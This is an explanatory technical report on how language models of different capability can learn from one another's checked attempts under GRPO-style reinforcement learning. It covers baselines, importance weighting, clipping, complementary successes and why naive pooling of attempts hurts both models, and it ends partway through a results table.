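# When a Weaker AI Agent Can Teach a Stronger One: Mutual Learning Between Agents of Unequal Capability

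## What the agents exchange and how a gain is measured

In artificial intelligence, mutual learning is training in which two or more models learn from one another's work as well as their own. When the models differ in ability, the weaker model can learn from the stronger one's better attempts. It is less obvious whether the stronger model can learn anything from the weaker one, and much of the 2026 research on shared training addresses this question.

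*Heterogeneous Agent Collaborative Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes training two language models from the Qwen3 family, one with 1.7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and one with 4 billion, on the same 7,500 or so mathematics problems. Each model wrote eight attempts at every problem, an automatic check marked all sixteen, and both models then trained on all sixteen. It is easy to see why the small model might learn from the large one's attempts, but less clear whether the large model can learn from those of a model that usually does worse.

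One reason for agents to learn from each other is to save computation. A company may keep a small model for quick replies and a larger one for hard questions. If it trains them separately, each model generates its own attempts and neither learns from the other's, although generating and checking attempts often takes most of the computation used in training.

### An average can hide reversals

In this report, an agent is "stronger" or "weaker" according to its average score over a set of tasks, and the capability gap is the difference between the two agents' averages before the exchange begins. On seven mathematics benchmarks, the untrained 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 0.338 and the 4-billion-parameter model 0.412, a gap of 7.4 points. But the smaller model scored higher on one of them, GSM8K, a set of school word problems, with 0.616 against 0.445. Without GSM8K the gap grows to 11.5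 points, so its size depends on the tests chosen as well as the models.

That reversal may be shallow. After training alone on the other problem set, the large model scored 0.877 on GSM8K and overtook the small one, which scored 0.826 after the same training. A jump of that size looks more like the result of learning to present answers properly than of learning arithmetic.

Reversals also happen within a single benchmark, but average scores don't show them. Suppose one model solves problems 1 to 6 out of ten and another solves problems 5 to 8. The first model averages 0.6 and the second 0.4, yet the second solves problems 7 and 8, which the first does not. In the attempts that Zhang and colleagues collected, the small model had the higher success rate on 627 of 7,424 problems.

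### How two models can differ

The same researchers sort pairs of models by three kinds of difference. Two models can share an architecture and size but differ in training, like Qwen3-4B and its instruction-tuned version. They can come from one family but differ in size, like the pair above. Or they can come from different families, like Qwen3-4B-Base and Meta's Llama3.2-3B-Instruct. Blagoev, Ersoy and colleagues (2026), in *F-TIS*, consider differences in size, in expertise (a general model versus one specialised in code) and in which parameters each participant trains, since someone with modest hardware may train only a small part of a model.

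Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each model family splits text differently. When a peer comes from another family, the learner has to convert the peer's attempt back to plain text and split it again before training on it. Qwen's and Llama's token counts for the same mathematical reasoning differ by only about 4%, but their tokens don't line up one to one.

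Zhang and colleagues present their three kinds of model pair in order of increasing difference, but the capability gap does not follow that order. The two models with identical architecture started 15.4 points apart, the Qwen and Llama pair 12.3, and the pair of different sizes only 7.4. A result reported for "similar" models may well come from a pair with a wide capability gap.

### What passes between the agents

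In most of the 2026 work on language models, agents exchange rollouts, which are complete attempts at a problem. *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models* (Liu, Ram and colleagues, 2026) tests three versions of sharing on the same base method: passing on whole rollouts, passing on only the scores (so that a learner grades its own attempts against the results of the whole pool), and passing on one verified solution when the learner has found none. All three need little bandwidth. In the system of Blagoev and colleagues, a rollout takes up eight bytes per token, enough for the token and the probability assigned to it by the agent that generated it.

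A model can also share the probability it assigned to every possible next token at each point in a text. These probabilities carry far more information per word than the text alone, but they are awkward to use when the two models have different vocabularies.

Labels carry less information. One agent supplies answers or judgements, and the other trains on them. Labels are most useful where no automatic check exists, but without a check, the agent being trained also learns the labeller's mistakes. By contrast, an agent can read advice and written notes while it works, without any change to its parameters.

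The last channel is live conversation, in which several agents contribute to one answer. An agent can learn from this channel too, but it usually does not train on its partners' words. *Compositional RL* (2026) places one trainable model among collaborators that the trainer does not own, some of them available only through a commercial interface. The trainable model is rewarded for the group's final answer but trains only on its own text.

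When agents learn through conversation, researchers must also decide whether to test a model with its partner or alone. A model that scores higher with a partner present has had help, so only a test without the partner shows whether it learned anything. In *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026) ran both tests. They trained a stronger model on solutions that it wrote jointly with a frozen weaker one. Working alone, it did about as well as a matched model trained without a partner, but it also kept nearly all of that performance when it had to share the work with the weaker model, a gain that solo scores would miss.

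### How a model learns from checked attempts

The core experiments all build on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A model attempts a problem, a verifier marks the attempt right or wrong, and training makes right attempts more likely without requiring worked solutions. The verifier can be an answer key, and *Hindsight-Privileged RLVR* (2026) lists symbolic checkers, software test suites and interactive environments.

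The usual update rule is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Older methods trained a second model, often as large as the first, to estimate how well an attempt ought to go. GRPO replaces that estimate with a comparison inside a group:

1. The model writes a group of attempts at one problem, often eight.
2. The verifier gives each attempt a reward, in the simplest case 1 for right and 0 for wrong.
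3. The average reward of the group becomes the reward baseline.
4. Each attempt receives an advantage: its reward minus the baseline, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.
5. Training raises the probability of every token in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it in attempts with a negative one.

In symbols, attempt $i$ with reward $r_i$ has the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}.$$

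In a group of eight attempts with six right and two wrong, the baseline is 0.75 and the standard deviation is √(0.75 × 0.25), about 0.433. Each right attempt gets 0.25 / 0.433, about +0.58, and each wrong one gets −0.75 / 0.433, about −1.73. This standard deviation is calculated by dividing the sum of squared deviations by the group size, as in the formula *MedLoc-R1* (2026) writes out. Dividing by one less than the group size, the other common convention, gives +0.54 and −1.62.

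The advantages in a group always sum to zero, so each attempt with the rarer outcome gets a larger advantage in absolute value. If one attempt in eight is right, it receives about +2.65 and each of the seven wrong attempts receives about −0.38. A single success on a hard problem therefore has a large effect on the model.

If all eight attempts are wrong, every reward equals the baseline and every advantage is zero. An all-fail group like this takes as much compute to generate as any other group but provides no learning signal. A group with eight right attempts provides none either, but there the model has less to learn. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that the spread of rewards within a group drives the update.

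All-fail groups are common on hard problems. A model with a 10% chance of success per attempt fails all eight of its independent attempts 43% of the time. The chance of failing every attempt falls to about 19% with sixteen attempts and about 3% with thirty-two. To get a correct solution to such a problem, we can either let the model try more often or check whether a peer has already solved it. Much of the argument about mutual learning is about which is the better use of the same money.

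### The importance ratio and clipping

GRPO assumes that the learner generated the attempts it trains on. This is only roughly true even in solo training, because a model often makes several updates on one batch, and after the first it differs slightly from the model that generated the batch. The importance ratio measures this difference by dividing the probability the learner now gives a piece of text by the probability given by the model that generated it. If the generating model gave a token a probability of 0.20 and the learner now gives it 0.30, the ratio is 1.5. Training multiplies the advantage by this ratio.

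Left alone, the multiplication invites trouble, since the learner can improve its objective by pushing the ratio ever further from 1. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, dealt with this by clipping. Writing $\rho$ for the ratio, $A$ for the advantage and $\varepsilon$ for a small margin, typically 0.2, training maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big).$$

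The learner gains nothing more by raising the ratio above 1.2 for a right attempt or lowering it below 0.8 for a wrong one. If the ratio has moved the wrong way, as when a right attempt has become less likely, the clip has no effect and the full correction applies.

Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 with no restraint. Clipping removes the incentive to push the ratio further outside the range but does not keep the ratio inside it, as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains. The original GRPO also penalizes the model for moving away from a reference copy, though many implementations now leave this penalty out, according to *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025).

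The ratio may matter very little in solo training. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K with attempts from older versions of itself. With clipping in place, results were nearly the same whether or not the ratio was used as a weight. A plain method without clipping collapsed.

Rules made for the small drift between a model and its older version must handle a much larger difference when the attempts come from a peer. For the 1.7-billion model, Zhang and colleagues computed a ratio averaged over the length of each attempt. On the model's own attempts, it stayed between 0.9996 and 1.0002 throughout training. On attempts by the 4-billion model, it averaged 0.896. This is a per-token figure, so the difference compounds. Over an answer of 700 tokens, about the average length in this work, it means the learner was more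 than 10³⁰ times less likely than the 4-billion model to write that exact text.

### Distillation

Distillation is the older way for one model to learn from another. The student trains to match the teacher's outputs or its predicted probabilities. In the on-policy version, the student writes a text, the teacher supplies probabilities for each next token, and the student shifts towards them. The student gets guidance at every token, whereas RLVR gives one mark for a whole attempt, and the method needs no verifier. But the student learns to resemble the teacher, including its errors. When Zhang and colleagues used the untrained 4-billion-parameter model as a frozen teacher, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 0.338 to 0.406, just below the teacher's 0.412. The same small model reached 0.467 when it trained alone on checked attempts.

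### Compared with what?

In that last comparison, the distilled model improved, but it would have improved more without a teacher. Studies of mutual learning use four main comparisons to measure gains, and these can lead to different conclusions.

The untrained model is the weakest comparison, because almost any sensible training beats it. A solo control is the same model trained alone on a stated budget. With equal rollouts, it generates as many attempts as it would in the shared run, but it has no peer attempts to read and so usually makes fewer updates. With doubled rollouts, it generates as many attempts itself as it would read in the shared run. A frozen peer supplies attempts but does not learn from the exchange, so this comparison separates the value of having a peer's attempts from the value of the two models improving together.

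Here is an invented example. A stronger model trains with a weaker peer and ends at 58%.

| Comparison run | Own attempts per problem | Peer attempts per problem | Score | Shared run's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0 | 0 | 40% | +18 |
| Solo, equal rollouts | 8 | 0 | 56% | +2 |
| Solo, doubled rollouts | 16 | 0 | 59% | −1 |
| Frozen peer | 8 | 8 | 57% | +1 |

The equal-rollout control shows that 16 points of the 18-point improvement came from practice that needed no peer, though an announcement could truthfully report all 18. The peer added two points, and the frozen-peer row suggests that about half of that benefit came from simply having the peer's attempts. The shared run scored one point below the doubled control, so the model's owner would have done better to let it practise more. However, the doubled run generated twice as many attempts for this one model, and an owner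 who needs both models anyway may accept a score one point lower to halve the number of attempts.

Small leads like these also need to be checked with repeated runs. When Zhang and colleagues trained each method with five random seeds and tested it on 500 problems, the standard deviation of its scores was typically 0.3 to 0.9 points. A one-point lead from a single run of each method therefore doesn't establish which method is better.

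Doubling the control's attempts per problem makes it harder to beat in some experiments than in others. In their experiments it was no harder to beat, since the 4-billion-parameter model trained alone scored 0.578 with eight attempts per problem and 0.575 with sixteen. *Learning Beyond What You Sample* (Jang, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested three base models, including the same 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and found that doubling the attempts added 0.8 to 1.2 points and quadrupling them added 1.2 to 3.1. In that setting, a one-point lead over the equal-rollout control is about what doubling the attempts would add.

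Another run, with the equal control's rollouts and the shared run's number of updates, would help test whether the extra updates explain the shared runs' lead. Zhang and colleagues trained one but report only its running time and memory use. The doubled control gives partial evidence. It had both the extra updates and fresh rollouts, and it gained nothing, so extra updates alone probably do not explain the lead.

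Jang and colleagues also compare total GPU-hours, the combined time that all the graphics processors spend on a job. This comparison makes sense when one run produces two trained models, as long as the total includes any earlier runs.

Two experiments tested whether a model still gains from a peer that does not learn from it, and their results differed. In the Qwen3 pair, the small model reached 0.493 when both models learned, but only 0.452 when the large one stayed frozen in its untrained state, which is below the 0.467 it reached with no peer. Jang and colleagues recorded a peer's attempts while it trained alone, then fed the recordings to a learner at the matching steps. These learners gained an average of 1.78 points over the equal-rollout control, compared with 2.11 in live exchange.

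The model pairs and methods differ, so the comparison is loose. One interpretation consistent with both results is that the learner needs a peer that keeps improving, and that whether the peer improves through the exchange or on its own beforehand matters much less.

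## Problems the weaker model solves and the stronger one does not

A model that is weaker on average can still offer a stronger one something new when it solves a problem that the stronger one keeps failing. A complementary success is a correct rollout on a problem that the peer failed in every rollout. The peer has only an all-fail group on that problem, so the solution could be very useful to it. Liu and colleagues train learners on such solutions, but the solutions' usefulness depends on how often they occur and whether the learner could have found them itself.

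### The chance of failing every attempt

If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, it fails all $n$ attempts with probability $(1-p)^n$. Suppose that on one problem the usual order is reversed, and the stronger model has a success chance of 0.05 while the weaker one has 0.2. With eight attempts each, their chances of failing every time are

$$(1-0.05)^8 \approx 0.66 \qquad\text{and}\qquad (1-0.2)^8 \approx 0.17.$$

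All of the stronger model's attempts in a group fail about 66% of the time, while the weaker model finds at least one solution 83% of the time. Multiplying 0.66 by 0.83 gives a 55% chance that only the weaker model succeeds, compared with about 6% for only the stronger model.

The stronger model could also try again. Eight more attempts would give it a 34% chance of at least one success, and it would need 35 to match the weaker model's chance with eight. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) studies a similar case, in which a model fails a whole group of attempts and then makes extra ones with guidance. It proves that guided attempts are more likely to produce a success than the same number of plain ones if and only if each guided attempt has a higher chance of being right. The same algebra applies to a peer's attempts, so the comparison depends only on the two models' success rates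 on that problem, not on their average success rates. If the weaker model is also smaller, its attempts take less compute, and it may be the better source even with a slightly lower success rate.

### How often it seems to happen

Zhang and colleagues found the smaller Qwen3 model ahead on 627 of the 7,424 problems they counted, or 8.4%. The larger model didn't fail on all of these. A problem counts towards the 627 even if the small model got six attempts right and the large one five, and in that case the large model already had plenty of correct solutions to learn from. Zhang and colleagues also saw problems that only the small model solved, but they don't report how many.

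Jang and colleagues measured how often each of two models solved problems that the other failed. They trained SmolLM3-3B-Base and Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately, with eight attempts per problem, and compared the results throughout training. On average, SmolLM3 solved 47.9% of the problems that Qwen failed on all eight attempts, and Qwen solved 18.7% of the problems that SmolLM3 failed on all eight.

After training alone, SmolLM3 averaged 32.6% on five mathematics benchmarks and Qwen averaged 31.2%, so SmolLM3 is only slightly stronger. That makes the 18.7% a weaker-to-stronger figure, but we can infer little from it about what a much weaker model could offer.

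The exchange is also more lopsided than the two percentages suggest, because each percentage is a share of a different set of failures. Problems that both models failed make up 52.1% of Qwen's all-fail groups and 81.3% of SmolLM3's, so Qwen must have had about 1.6 times as many all-fail groups. If we treat the averages as a single count, SmolLM3 had roughly four complementary successes for every one of Qwen's.

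In one example, the weaker model, Qwen, solved a geometry problem that the stronger model, SmolLM3, did not. Six points lie on a line, a seventh point G lies off it, and the task is to find the area of a triangle with a corner at G. SmolLM3 placed G on the line, got an area of zero, and wrote that this indicated a misunderstanding, but never corrected the error. Qwen gave G an unknown height, found the height from two known distances, and reached the right answer of 468. In another example, SmolLM3 calculated a matrix's norm correctly except that it left out the final square root, so it answered 16 instead of 4. It might well have avoided this mistake on another try.

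### How much of this is luck

With only eight attempts per model, luck can easily reverse the order of two models. Suppose the stronger model's true success rate on a problem is 0.6 and the weaker one's is 0.4. Writing $X$ and $Y$ for their numbers of correct attempts out of eight, the chance that the weaker model scores higher is

$$P(Y>X)=\sum_{k=0}^{7}P(X=k)\,P(Y>k)\approx 0.14.$$

They tie another 14% of the time. False reversals are more common when the true rates are closer. With true rates of 0.6 and 0.5, the weaker model comes out ahead 25% of the time. If both rates are 0.5, each model comes out ahead 40% of the time.

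Zhang and colleagues trained for one pass through the data, in batches of 128 problems. Since 7,424 is exactly 58 batches, each success rate in their count probably comes from a single group of eight attempts. Suppose the stronger model's true success rate was 0.6 and the small model's was 0.5 on a third of the problems, and the small model never scored higher on the rest. Luck alone would then account for the 8.4%. Luck may explain much less than that, because the small model rarely scores higher by chance on problems that both models nearly always solve or nearly always fail. But the 8.4% figure alone doesn't prove that the small model was really better on any of these problems. Both models were also changing during the run, so the figure doesn't describe the models before or after training.

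A different check for the figures from Jang and colleagues is to ask how many of its own failed problems each model would solve with eight fresh attempts. If SmolLM3's true success rate on each of its failed problems were 2.6% per attempt, it would solve 18.7% of them, the same share that Qwen solved. Qwen would need a success rate of about 7.8% per attempt on its own failed problems to match the 47.9% of them that SmolLM3 solved.

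Rates like these are plausible. In *Reinforce-Ada*, Xiong, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue that when every attempt at a problem fails, the reason is often that there were too few attempts. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 26.5% of a set of training problems with one attempt at each, and 81.3% with 256. Their training method therefore makes more attempts at the hard problems, for example by sampling until it has enough correct answers. This is a harder baseline for a peer to beat than doubling the number of attempts at every problem.

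*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found something similar on a smaller scale. After training, a model solved 29 school word problems that it had got wrong when it always chose the most likely next token. Before training, the model had also solved all 29 when it was given 64 randomly sampled attempts at each.

Even if the stronger model could eventually solve everything the weaker one solves, the weaker one could still be useful, as long as its success rate on particular problems really is higher. If the stronger model solves a problem once in 256 attempts and the weaker one solves it one time in five, the weaker one would supply a solution in far fewer attempts.

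### Measuring real reversals

More attempts would help separate real reversals from luck. If the stronger model's true solve rate on a problem is 0.6 and the weaker model's is 0.4, the chance that the weaker model scores higher falls below 1% with 64 attempts per model. Held-out resampling takes less compute. It uses the first eight attempts to pick out the problems on which the weaker model seems better, then compares the models on those problems using only fresh attempts. If the weaker model's original lead was luck, the stronger model should usually move back ahead.

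Testing the 627 problems this way, with 64 fresh attempts by each model, would take about 80,000 rollouts, compared with the about 119,000 that the two models generated during training. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Jang and colleagues report such a test.

The closest evidence is older. *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) studied BERT, a language model, trained to classify text. On one task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, a single BERT-Large model did worse than a single model of the smaller BERT-Base size on 4.5% of examples. But two BERT-Base models that differed only in the random seed of their final training gave different answers on 8% of examples.

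To correct for this, they trained 50 copies of each size and measured how often the copies got each example right. They then formed two mixed groups, each with half of the small copies and half of the large ones. Because both groups have the same make-up, any difference between them is due to chance. BERT-Large was at least 40 percentage points less accurate than the much smaller BERT-Mini on 4.2% of examples. Between the mixed groups, a difference that large in the same direction appeared on only 0.35%. So BERT-Mini was truly better on at least about 4% of examples, even though BERT-Large was 10 points more accurate overall. When BERT-Base was compared with BERT-Large, the lower bound was 1.2%.

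Wrong labels explain some of these reversals, but not all. Zhong and colleagues inspected examples that BERT-Mini nearly always got right and BERT-Large nearly always got wrong. They judged 66% of the labels correct, 9% wrong and 17% debatable. Among other examples, they judged 5% wrong and 5% debatable. In RLVR, the verifier would reward a weaker model's mistake if it matched a wrong label, and the exchange would then pass that mistake to the stronger model as a success.

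This is good evidence that real reversals exist, though BERT classifies sentences and doesn't write out solutions. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared models that do, before and after reinforcement learning, which usually raises the score on a single attempt. Given many attempts, a Qwen model without this training solved 23 of the 30 problems in a 2024 mathematics competition. Its trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. In a sample of programming problems, the model without this training solved four that the trained one didn't, and the trained one solved one that the other didn't. Here the model that does worse on a typical attempt solves more problems over many attempts, although differences of a few problems could be chance.

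### Larger and newer models

Among current models, weaker ones often appear to solve problems that stronger ones fail. On 193 puzzles in *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), Anthropic's Opus 5.5 solved 139 and its predecessor Opus 4.8 solved 127. The older model solved 15 of the 54 puzzles that the newer one failed, or 28%. Still, models tend to fail on the same puzzles. Opus 5.5 failed 28% of all the puzzles but 73% of those that GPT-6.1 failed.

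*KWBench* (2026) tested models on professional tasks. The best model passed 61 tasks and the runner-up passed 47, including 21 that the best model failed. However, *KWBench* notes that it can't rule out a single underlying ability plus measurement noise as the explanation.

Repeated runs of one model show roughly how large that noise can be. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) tests whether models can write formal specifications, precise statements of what a program must do. GPT-5.3-Codex solved about 57% of the problems in each of three runs, but 76% of the problems were solved in at least one run and only 35% in all three. These figures imply that one run solved, on average, about 31% of the problems that another run failed. That is slightly more than the share of Opus 5.5's failures that Opus 4.8 solved. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but a second run of the same model can look just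 as complementary as a different model.

Three different models together solved 84% of the specification problems, while one model run three times solved 76% of the same set. The extra eight points may come from the models having different strengths, or one of the other models may be better than the one that was run three times. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 84 problems that neither of the others did, but most of the problems Opus 4.6 solved were also solved by at least one of the other two.

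In programming studies, some models solve problems that no other model solves, even when each model gets several tries. In *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair* (2025), ten models each wrote ten answers per problem. CodeLlama 7B solved fewer than half as many problems as DeepSeek 6B, but it solved two that no other model did. *What Compact MoE Models Reveal About Coding Harnesses* (2026) tested several models with different harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools. Every model fixed some issues that none of the others fixed with any harness. These results make pure luck a less likely explanation, but rare lucky attempts would also produce a few such successes across many models and hundreds of problems.

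### What wrong attempts may add

A weaker model's wrong attempts might be useful too, since GRPO also trains on the wrong attempts in a mixed group. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* gives the expected first update for a group with $m$ right attempts out of $K$ as

$$\sqrt{m(K-m)}\,(\mu^{+}-\mu^{-}),$$

where $\mu^{+}$ is the average direction that makes a right attempt more likely and $\mu^{-}$ is the same for a wrong attempt. The wrong attempts together carry as much weight as the right ones. If a peer's right and wrong attempts share a writing style, the subtraction should cancel much of that style and leave more of what separates a right answer from a wrong one.

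Zhang and colleagues credit part of their gains to "informative errors" from the weaker model, but they acknowledge that they don't separate the contribution of wrong attempts from that of correct ones.

Jang and colleagues tested whether the peer's wrong attempts matter. When each learner received the peer's whole group of attempts on selected problems, SmolLM3 scored 37.1% and Qwen 33.4%. When it received only the correct attempts, they scored 29.2% and 29.5%, worse than either model did alone. The wrong attempts therefore mattered in this method, but they may have helped by offsetting the pull towards the peer's way of writing rather than by teaching the learners to recognise and avoid particular mistakes. Without them, every peer attempt had a positive advantage, so nothing offset that pull. Pairing the peer's correct attempts with the learner's own failures would help distinguish these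 explanations.

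## Why pooling everyone's attempts can harm both models

A peer's attempts can contain useful solutions and still make a poor training set. In naive pooling, each model trains on every model's attempts as if they were its own. Zhang and colleagues used this as a control for their method, which weights a peer's attempts by its capability. In one of their pairs, the stronger model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, averaged 0.789 on the seven benchmarks before training and 0.691 after pooling. Its peer, Qwen3-4B, fell from 0.635 to 0.583. When each model trained only on its own attempts, their averages rose from the same starting points to 0.799 and 0.684.

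Pooling left both models worse than if they had not been trained. This capability discrepancy problem has two causes. The average of both models' rewards is the wrong baseline for either model, and one model may readily write text that the other would almost never write.

### A shared average suits neither model

Suppose the stronger model gets 6 of 8 attempts at a problem right and the weaker one gets 2 of 8. When each model trains alone, its advantages sum to zero. When they pool their attempts, 8 of 16 are right, so the baseline and the standard deviation are both 0.5. Every right attempt gets an advantage of +1 and every wrong one gets −1.

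| Model | Right attempt, alone | Wrong attempt, alone | Right attempt, pooled | Wrong attempt, pooled | Sum of own advantages, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger (6 of 8) | +0.58 | −1.73 | +1 | −1 | +4 |
| Weaker (2 of 8) | +1.73 | −0.58 | +1 | −1 | −4 |

The stronger model usually solves this problem, so it has most to learn from its two errors. Pooling reduces the weight of those errors and gives its six successes 1.7 times as much credit as before, so training rewards it for what it already does well. The weaker model has most to learn from its two successes, but pooling cuts their weight by about 40% and makes its usual failures count for more, so training discourages its attempts overall.

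The sums of +4 and −4 look alarming, but on a model's own attempts they do less damage than they seem to. We can split the stronger model's pooled advantage into two parts:

$$\frac{r-0.5}{0.5}=\frac{r-0.75}{0.5}+0.5.$$

The first part compares the attempt with the model's own average, and the second is a bonus of 0.5 for every attempt, right or wrong. The weaker model gets a penalty of 0.5 instead. Liu and colleagues prove that a constant like this doesn't change the expected update from a learner's own attempts, provided that it doesn't depend on the attempt being scored. If $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the learner writes text $y$, and $\nabla$ is the gradient with respect to its parameters, a constant $b$ contributes

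$$b\sum_y \pi(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)=b\,\nabla\sum_y\pi(y)=b\,\nabla 1=0.$$

Probabilities must sum to one, so training can't make every possible text more likely, and over many samples the bonus cancels out.

With only eight samples it doesn't cancel exactly, and the remainder is noise. Liu and colleagues show that the variance of the update grows with the squared distance between the baseline and an ideal baseline. If right and wrong attempts produce gradients of similar size, the ideal baseline for the stronger model is its own success rate, 0.75. The average squared difference between reward and baseline is 0.1875 with that baseline and 0.25 with the pooled baseline, a third more. Pooling can also reduce noise if the pooled average is closer to the ideal than the average of the learner's own few attempts.

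The constant does more harm on the peer's attempts because it cancels out only on text the learner generated. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) explains that a baseline leaves the expected update unchanged on a model's own samples but not on another model's. In the example, the stronger model's attempts carry a total of +4 and the weaker model's carry −4, whichever model is learning. Part of the update therefore pushes both models to write more like the stronger one and less like the weaker one, regardless of whether an answer is right.

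The choice of baseline can therefore change what a model learns from a peer, as well as how noisy the learning is. In *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues write that a higher baseline generally penalises low-reward samples more, while a lower one emphasises high-reward samples more.

### A peer's text can be unlikely for the learner

Even with a suitable baseline, the learner would still be training on its peer's attempts rather than its own. The standard correction weights each update by the importance ratio, $\rho(y)=\pi(y)/\mu(y)$, where $\mu(y)$ is the peer's probability of writing the text. On average, the weighted updates then equal those the learner would get from its own attempts.

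The cost is noise. Over the peer's attempts, the average squared weight is

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[\rho^2]=\sum_y\mu(y)\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\right)^2=\sum_y\frac{\pi(y)^2}{\mu(y)}=1+\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\mu).$$

Here $\chi^2$ is the chi-square divergence, $\sum_y(\pi(y)-\mu(y))^2/\mu(y)$, which is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as they differ. Liu and colleagues show that if no unweighted update is larger than $C$, the variance of the weighted update is at most $C^2(1+\chi^2)$.

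For a two-outcome case, suppose the learner solves a problem with algebra 90% of the time and with a diagram 10% of the time, while the peer does the opposite. The peer's algebra attempts get a weight of 0.9/0.1 = 9, and its diagram attempts get 0.1/0.9, about 0.11. The average weight is 1, as it should be, but the average squared weight is

$$0.1\times 9^2+0.9\times 0.11^2\approx 8.1.$$

The learner needs roughly eight of the peer's attempts to learn as much as it would from one of its own. There is a 43% chance that none of the eight uses algebra, in which case the whole group counts for less than one attempt. If exactly one does, it outweighs the other seven combined by more than ten to one.

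Long answers make this much worse, because the weights multiply from token to token. Suppose that at every token the learner chooses between two options with probabilities 0.55 and 0.45, while the peer chooses each with probability 0.5. Then $1+\chi^2$ is 1.01 for one token, but $1.01^{700}$, or about 1,060, for 700 independent choices. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) note in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* that the variance of whole-text weights typically grows exponentially with length, which makes these weights impractical for training language models.

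Clipping the weights reduces the noise but also removes most of the correction. If we limit the weights in the algebra example to between 0.8 and 1.2, algebra attempts get 1.2 instead of 9 and diagram attempts get 0.8 instead of 0.11. Algebra then makes up 14% of the total weight, compared with 90% of the learner's own attempts, so the updates mostly concern the peer's way of solving the problem.

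The clipping rule used in PPO and GRPO can also treat right and wrong peer attempts differently. If the importance ratio uses the peer's recorded probabilities, it often starts below the lower limit. The rule then blocks the update from a wrong attempt, as if training had already made that attempt unlikely enough, but allows the update from a right one. In the solo runs by Zhang and colleagues, the limits were 0.9997 and 1.0004, far above the small model's average ratio on its peer's text. Those limits would block the updates from nearly all the peer's wrong attempts. This could hurt learning, because Jang and colleagues found that learners given only a peer's correct attempts did worse than models trained alone. Zhang and colleagues describe their control only as shared rollouts without their corrections, so it is unclear whether this happened in that control.

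Cao and colleagues also studied when a model that has reached the best possible policy will keep it while training on another model's samples. For a broad class of updates, they prove that this requires either importance weights computed over the whole text or a particular baseline combined with a penalty for moving away from a reference model. Naive pooling without such a penalty generally meets neither condition, so it could make even an ideal model worse.

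### When the peer's attempts push the wrong way

Liu and colleagues built a small example in which the gradient from a peer's attempts opposes the learner's own. A problem has three possible answers, and only A is right. The learner usually gives the wrong answer B, and the peer nearly always gives the wrong answer C. The table shows one version, where a "push" is the expected change to an answer's logit, the score that the model converts into a probability.

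| Answer | Learner's probability | Peer's probability | Advantage | Push from own attempts | Push from peer's attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (right) | 0.333 | 0.04 | +0.667 | +0.222 | +0.124 |
| B (wrong) | 0.627 | 0.04 | −0.333 | −0.209 | +0.170 |
| C (wrong) | 0.04 | 0.92 | −0.333 | −0.013 | −0.295 |

Training on the learner's own attempts raises the probability of A and lowers that of B, as it should. Training on the peer's attempts mainly lowers the probability of C, which the learner rarely chose anyway. When C becomes less likely, the other answers gain roughly in proportion to how likely they already are, so most of the increase goes to B, the learner's usual mistake. A small step in this direction makes the learner less likely to answer correctly.

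This example uses the learner's own success rate as the baseline, so all the damage comes from the mismatch between the models. Exact importance weights would correct the direction of the updates on average, but $1+\chi^2$ is 12.6 here, so the updates would be very noisy.

However, this is the effect of training on the peer's attempts alone. If the learner trained on an equal mix of its own attempts and the peer's, it would still improve, though at a little under half the rate per attempt that it would get from only its own. For the total effect to become harmful, the peer's attempts would have to outnumber the learner's by about 23 to 1 in this version of the example, and by about 4 to 1 in the most extreme version. The example proves that a peer's attempts can make a learner worse, but it doesn't by itself explain why two models sharing equally would both get worse.

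### What happened in experiments

Zhang and colleagues tested naive pooling on six pairs. The solo runs below used Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), a variant of GRPO that uses one length-averaged importance ratio per attempt. These controls had the same number of rollouts as the pooled runs but half as many updates.

| Pair | Model | Untrained | Solo | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B and its instruction-tuned version | Qwen3-4B | 0.635 | 0.684 | 0.583 |
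| | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 0.789 | 0.799 | 0.691 |
| Two sizes of Qwen3 | 1.7B-Base | 0.338 | 0.467 | 0.425 |
| | 4B-Base | 0.412 | 0.578 | 0.526 |
| Two larger sizes of Qwen3 | 4B-Base | 0.412 | 0.578 | 0.526 |
| | 8B-Base | 0.441 | 0.606 | 0.583 |
| Qwen3 and Llama3.2 | Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.412 | 0.578 | 0.526 |
| | Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.289 | 0.351 | 0.294 |
| Smaller Qwen3 and Llama3.2 | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.338 | 0.467 | 0.407 |
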